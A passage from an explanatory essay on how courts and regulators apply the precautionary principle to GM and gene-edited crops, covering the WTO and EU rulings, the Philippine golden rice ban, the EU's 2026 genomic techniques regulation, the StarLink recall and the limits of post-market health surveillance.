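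The standard was otherwise fairly lenient. As the European Commission noted with approval, the Appellate Body rejected an earlier finding that a risk assessment must quantify the risk and show that it reaches some minimum. Governments may also rely on a respectable minority of scientists. The EU still lost because its studies dealt with the hormones in general, not with their residues in meat.

George Lucier, an expert in the case, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that perhaps one of those cases would come from hormone-treated meat. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because Lucier had not studied the residues. If the estimate was right, researchers could never have confirmed it by counting cancers among people who eat beef. They could still have measured the residues, which is roughly what the Appellate Body wanted, but such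 measurements are impossible when nobody has identified the substance.

The EU won a similar case in its own courts in 2002. It had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. The maker, Pfizer, argued that the EU had misjudged the risk and misapplied the precautionary principle. The Court of First Instance rejected all Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment agency.

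*Precautionary Principle: New Developments in the Case Law of the Court of First Instance* quotes the court's ruling, which did not require conclusive evidence that the risk was real but ruled out "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The ban met this standard because officials had named a harm and a plausible way for it to happen. Lexploria reproduces a later case about relaxing the rules for sheep and goats with a brain disease, in which an EU judge explained the standard by saying that zero risk cannot exist, so precaution can apply only where there is some actual risk.

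Under these rulings, a government cannot ban a product just because nobody can prove it safe. The rulings could also lead judges to ignore a reasonable argument. A government may have evidence that a certain kind of plant often has unexpected effects, even if it cannot say what the next one will be. Such evidence should not count as conjecture, but neither ruling settles whether it does.

### May a government wait until it is sure?

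The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003 that the EU had stopped approving GM crops. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, causing "undue delay". The EU had argued, among other things, that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that a careful assessment takes time, but not that caution justifies putting off a decision indefinitely.

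The panel also ruled against six EU countries that had banned crops the EU had approved. WTO rules let a country act provisionally when there is too little evidence for a risk assessment, as long as it then looks for the missing evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The six countries could not use this exception because the EU's scientific committees had been able to assess the crops. The panel did not decide whether GM food is safe or whether the EU may require approval before sale.

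An Italian farmer, Giorgio Fidenato, brought a similar question to the EU's Court of Justice. He had planted the Bt maize MON810, which the EU allowed but Italy had banned in 2013. Italy based its ban on research that EFSA said contained nothing new enough to change its own assessment. In 2017 the court ruled that a country may take emergency action against an approved GM crop only if it is evident that the crop is likely to pose a serious risk. The precautionary principle did not lower that threshold, because the crop had already been through a full assessment.

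By then, a 2015 law allowed EU countries to ban the growing of GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use, and Italy had used it. The law seems sensible, since a government that does not want a crop no longer has to claim it has found a hazard.

In 2018 the Court of Justice came closer to accepting an argument based on unlisted harms. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and other groups had asked whether gene-edited plants fell under EU law on GM organisms. That law exempts older kinds of mutation breeding because they have a long safety record. The court held that the exemption did not cover methods developed mostly after 2001, so gene-edited plants needed full approval. The court did not have to identify a substance in any edited plant that might make people ill, because the lack of a long safety record was enough to require tests, though not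 to justify a ban.

The weakness of this reasoning is that a breeding method's safety record doesn't establish the safety of each new plant it produces. If a breeder uses radiation to create a new barley, it will contain mutations that nobody has eaten before, but EU law still doesn't require a GM assessment.

### The ruling that stopped golden rice

Philippine courts give precaution more force than governments did at Rio, where they agreed only that uncertainty was no excuse for inaction. Under the Philippine rules for environmental cases, a judge who finds a lack of full scientific certainty about the effects of an activity must apply the precautionary principle. The judge must also give the benefit of the doubt to the people's constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology, so uncertainty can decide the case.

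Campaigners first used these rules against Bt aubergine. The Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) recounts that it ordered a halt to field trials in 2013 and that the Supreme Court agreed in December 2015. The judges said the risk of severe and permanent harm was still uncertain, and that contamination could be disastrous in a country with so many native species. Seven months later, the Supreme Court withdrew its decision because the trials had already finished. It added that data from the trials might be useful and that a ruling could hold back research.

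That remark points to a problem with the first decision. Field trials are one of the main ways to learn how a crop behaves, so a court that stops them because too little is known makes it harder to get the knowledge it demands. The WTO's rule for provisional measures avoids this by requiring the government to look for the missing evidence.

In October 2022, Greenpeace, the farmers' network Masipag and others went to court again, this time against both golden rice and Bt aubergine. Opponents had told regulators that nobody had done feeding tests for safety and that the beta-carotene broke down quickly unless farmers vacuum-packed the rice. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals halted commercial growing and field tests of both crops. According to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*, the halt was to last until the developers had dealt with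 all safety, health and legal issues.

The court modified its decision on 15 August 2024. PhilRice, the state institute that leads the Philippines' golden rice project, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. The Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) cites the US Department of Agriculture as saying that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case on 1 December 2025.

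How long the ban lasts depends on what counts as dealing with "all" the safety issues. PhilRice can do particular feeding tests if opponents want them, but it can never comply if they want certainty. The benefit-of-the-doubt rule is also of little help to a judge when there are doubts on both sides. Children who lack vitamin A have a right to health too, and the court cannot be certain that the ban does them no harm.

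### The EU's two categories of gene-edited plant

The EU has become less strict about some gene-edited plants. The European Parliament and Council adopted the *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026/1388) on 17 June 2026. The European Commission states that the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the existing GM rules.

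The regulation covers plants whose developers changed DNA at chosen places, or inserted DNA from a plant that breeders could have crossed with the crop. It leaves out plants with genes from unrelated species, so Bt maize and golden rice stay under the older law. Category 1 is for plants that nature or conventional breeding could also have produced. To qualify, a plant has to meet these limits:

- Each edit may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters, or delete any number of them.
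- There may be no more than three such edits in any one protein-coding sequence.
- DNA from a related plant must go in as a continuous stretch. It must not interrupt one of the crop's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists among plants that breeders can use.
- There may be no more than 20 changes for each set of chromosomes. That allows 40 in maize, which has two sets, and 80 in the common potato, which has four.

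A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance cannot be in category 1, however small its edits are. Gene-edited plants that the regulation covers but that are not in category 1 fall into category 2, and they still need a risk assessment, authorisation, labels and traceability.

Officials normally have 30 working days to check whether a plant meets the criteria for category 1, and this check involves no risk assessment. If the plant passes, the GM rules no longer apply to it. Seed packets must be labelled "NGT-1", and the plant is listed in a public database, but the food needs no GM label. Organic farmers are not allowed to use these plants.

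Governments can still take emergency measures against a dangerous food. A food also needs an assessment under the law on novel foods if an edit changes its composition enough to affect its nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances. But the check for category 1 does not require anyone to measure the composition, so a developer might not notice an unexpected change. Developers do have to show that no foreign DNA remains from the editing process. Researchers overlooked bacterial DNA in the hornless bulls for three years, which shows why that requirement is useful.

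The limits are based on how much DNA has changed, which is a rough guide to how much the plant has changed. The strongest argument for them is consistency, because a breeder who gets the same mutation with radiation needs no assessment, and no laboratory can tell the two plants apart if their DNA is identical. In 2000 the Commission had already said that officials should treat comparable cases alike. However, most random mutations do nothing, while engineers choose places that matter, so 20 well-chosen edits could alter a plant's chemistry much more than 20 accidental ones.

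The exclusions are harder to defend as precautions against unknown harms, because they respond to known ones. Lawmakers worried that heavy herbicide use produces resistant weeds and that insecticidal plants may hurt pollinators. They acknowledged that the weed problem arises "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the regulation does nothing about herbicide-tolerant plants from conventional breeding. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti count the exclusions among the reform's limitations in their review, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*.

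Even in category 2, officials will rely less on untargeted tests. Developers must always describe the parent plant and the change to its DNA, but they must supply toxicity, allergy and composition data only if needed to address the "risk hypothesis", a specific idea of how the plant might do harm. Dropping 90-day rat trials would be a small loss because they detect so little. Dropping a broad comparison of the plant's composition could matter more, because it sometimes reveals unsuspected changes.

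### Who is being precautionary?

Both sides say the precautionary principle supports them. Article 1 of the regulation commits the EU to a high level of protection "in accordance with the precautionary principle". Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through the European Parliament, described gene editing as "safe, science-based" in a statement in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

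Critics think the law abandons the principle. Ingredients Network reports that Jutta Jaksche of VZBV, the German consumer federation, accused the Commission of "watering down" the risk assessment. Jaksche cited Germany's nature conservation agency, which insists the EU must not undermine a legally binding principle. A statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said lawmakers had abolished minimum rights for consumers, breeders and the food sector.

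Some supporters agree that the law is less precautionary and like it for that reason. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Europe’s small step to unwind its science-free precautionism of crop biotech* (2026) welcomes it as a break from a "precautionary reflex".

Much of this disagreement is again about which plants count as similar. Requiring special tests for a category 1 wheat is arbitrary if it resembles other new wheats, but if it belongs to a new kind of plant with a short record, removing the assessment removes a precaution. The principle does not specify which comparison to use.

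### Margins, barriers and variety

An approval decision, however careful, can turn out to be wrong. Several measures limit the damage from a mistake whatever its cause.

One response is to add a safety margin, like the hundredfold margin that toxicologists use for pesticide residues. It combines a factor of ten, in case people are more sensitive than animals, with another factor of ten, in case some people are more sensitive than others. The margin also protects against harms they did not look for, as long as those harms weaken at lower doses. Similarly, spare shutdown capacity at the South Texas reactor made up for control rods that got stuck for a reason nobody had foreseen.

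A safety margin adds expense or reduces usefulness, since engineers have to build more than they expect to need and farmers have to use less of a product than they could. For a whole food, a margin would mean eating less of it. A government could require millers to mix one part GM maize with nine parts other maize, which would cut the dose of anything harmful in the GM maize by 90% but also lose most of the crop's benefit. Even a large margin may not prevent allergic reactions, because a trace of a protein can be enough to cause one.

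Another measure is to put several independent barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. Suppose that each of three barriers fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

But if a single event with a one in 1,000 chance of happening could defeat all three barriers, the total risk is about one in 1,000. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled backup power for several reactors. Designers may not have thought of such an event, so unlisted hazards can make a system much less safe than the multiplied probabilities suggest.

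Aventis CropScience, the maker of StarLink maize, was supposed to require farmers to sign agreements, keep a 660-foot strip between StarLink and other maize, and sell the harvest only for animal feed or industrial use. These measures failed because they all depended on farmers and grain dealers knowing about the restrictions, and many did not.

Growing several varieties of a crop protects a region from losing the whole harvest. Suppose that each variety has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. A region with a single variety has a 1% chance of losing everything. If it divides its land equally among ten varieties that fail independently, it will practically never lose everything, but the chance of losing at least a tenth of the harvest rises to

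1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The average loss is the same in both cases. Diversity makes a catastrophe less likely but small losses more frequent, which is better for people who could survive a small loss but not a large one. Farmers also give up some income because they cannot all plant the best variety. Diversity fails when the varieties share a hidden weakness, as most American maize hybrids did in 1970.

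### Why start with a small release?

EU law on releasing GM organisms follows a step-by-step principle. Developers move from the laboratory to small field trials and then to larger ones, taking each step only if evidence from the earlier steps supports it. Governments can apply the same principle to sales by allowing them in one region first.

Suppose a new food gives one in 10,000 eaters a serious, unusual illness within a few months. If 100,000 people eat it in the first year, about ten fall ill. Doctors may well notice ten cases of such an unusual illness, as they did with the contaminated L-tryptophan, and the government can then stop the release. If 100 million people had eaten the food from the start, about 10,000 would have fallen ill by then.

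The drawback is that everyone else has to wait. In the rough calculation, golden rice saved six of every 10,000 children over four and a half years. At that rate, a two-year delay in a region with a million young children would mean about 270 deaths that the rice could have prevented. The delay may still be worthwhile, but a regulator should count those deaths.

Starting with a small release gives almost no protection against slow harms. A government would have to keep the release small for 20 years to learn anything about a disease that takes 20 years to develop, and hardly any developer could afford to wait that long.

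### How did StarLink come back?

To reverse a release, a government first has to find the product. In the EU, any business that handles GM food must record who supplied it and who bought it, and keep the records for five years. These rules add paperwork and testing costs, and they work much better for harms that appear quickly than for those that appear slowly. If researchers link a disease to a food after 20 years, the records of who sold it will probably be gone.

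StarLink shows how far a recall can succeed under weaker rules. American farmers planted it from 1998 to 2000, when it covered less than 1% of the country's maize land. But farmers and dealers mix grain from many fields, so a small crop could contaminate a much larger amount. A coalition of campaign groups, not regulators, discovered the problem. The coalition paid a laboratory to test supermarket products and announced in September 2000 that it had found StarLink DNA in taco shells.

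Companies recalled nearly 300 products. Aventis gave up its licence to sell the seed, and Aventis and the government bought back much of the harvest and contaminated seed. Grain companies tested millions of samples in the following years. In 2008, more than seven years after the discovery, the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that so little of the protein remained in the food supply that testing could stop.

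The recall cost American maize growers between $26 million and $288 million in lost revenue, by one estimate, and a legal settlement with farmers came to $110 million. StarLink apparently did little or no harm to health. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined reports from 28 people whose symptoms fitted an allergic reaction and found no evidence in the blood samples it obtained that StarLink was responsible. Scientific advisers warned that the blood test could not completely rule out an allergy. Later, a man who blamed StarLink for his symptoms ate it in a controlled test and had no reaction.

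StarLink was easier to remove than other possible mistakes would be. Laboratories could test for its DNA and protein. Most farmers buy new hybrid maize seed every year, so the supply of StarLink seed ran out soon after companies stopped selling it, and maize rarely survives for long without farmers. A GM lawn grass that escaped from field trials in Oregon in 2003 has been much harder to remove, and was still growing wild there more than ten years later.

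A recall also cannot undo what people have already eaten. If StarLink had caused a cancer that takes 20 years to develop, the people who ate it between 1998 and 2000 would still have been at risk, and hardly any of them would have known they had eaten it.

### Would anyone notice a 10% rise in a common disease?

A 2001 EU directive requires developers to watch for harmful effects that nobody predicted. They must submit a monitoring plan with two parts. Case-specific monitoring follows up risks named in the assessment, and general surveillance looks for harmful effects on health or the environment that the assessment did not anticipate.

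The search is fairly limited. For MON810, which farmers grow mostly in Spain, the company has relied largely on an annual questionnaire to about 250 farmers and reviews of new research. By the rule of three, if none of the 250 reports a problem, up to about 1.2% of farms could still have it. Farmers may notice strange weeds or sick animals, but they cannot tell whether people who eat the maize get more heart disease. For imported crops, companies mostly ask traders and processors to pass on reports of anything unusual.

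A health service with good records could do better. Suppose 1% of adults develop a certain disease each year, half of all adults eat a new food, and eating it raises the rate by a tenth, to 1.1%. The table shows how many people researchers would have to follow for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

| How well researchers know who eats the food | Rates they would compare | People needed in each group |
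|---|---|---|
| They know exactly | 1.1% and 1% | 163,000 |
| They classify 80% of people correctly | 1.08% and 1.02% | 453,000 |
| They classify 60% correctly | 1.06% and 1.04% | 4.1 million |
| They do not know at all | No comparison possible | No number is enough |

In the third row, 60% of the people recorded as eaters eat the food, and so do 40% of those recorded as non-eaters. Most of the difference between the groups disappears, so the study has to be 25 times as large as it would be with perfect records.

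Even with perfect records, a difference in disease rates between eaters and non-eaters would not show that the food was the cause. Suppose smoking triples the risk of the disease, and 27% of eaters smoke but only 20% of non-eaters do. The eaters would then have a 10% higher rate of the disease even if the food were harmless. Researchers can correct for smoking if they have asked about it, but not for a habit they have no data on.

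If nobody can tell who eats the food, officials have only the national total of cases. A country with 10 million adults would normally have 100,000 new cases a year, and 105,000 once half of the adults eat the food. That increase is far too large to be due to chance, but if the food took ten years to become popular, cases would rise by only about 0.5% a year. An ageing population or a better diagnostic test could easily have the same effect, and nobody would have a particular reason to suspect the food.

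Surveillance also produces false alarms, as feeding trials do. Officials who compare the rates of 200 diseases should expect about ten false alarms by chance. They would have to pay for further studies to check them, and people might stop eating a useful food in the meantime.

The new regulation will make some of these comparisons harder. Category 1 plants need no monitoring plan of their own, and the developer of a category 2 plant can avoid environmental monitoring by showing that it is unnecessary. The Commission must track the effects of gene-edited plants, including unintended effects on health, and its first report is due three to seven years after the first plant gets through the procedure. But because category 1 food carries no label, researchers usually won't be able to find out who has eaten it, although they will be able to find out which varieties are on sale.

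Labels alone would not solve this, because shoppers do not usually record what they buy, and meat and milk from animals raised on GM feed still need no GM label.

A cheaper way to get a comparison is to release a new food in some regions a few years before others and watch whether illness rises there first. Nobody has to know what each person eats, as long as people in the early regions eat much more of the food than people elsewhere. This could work for a staple grown and eaten locally, such as golden rice, but hardly for starch or oil, which manufacturers sell across a whole continent.
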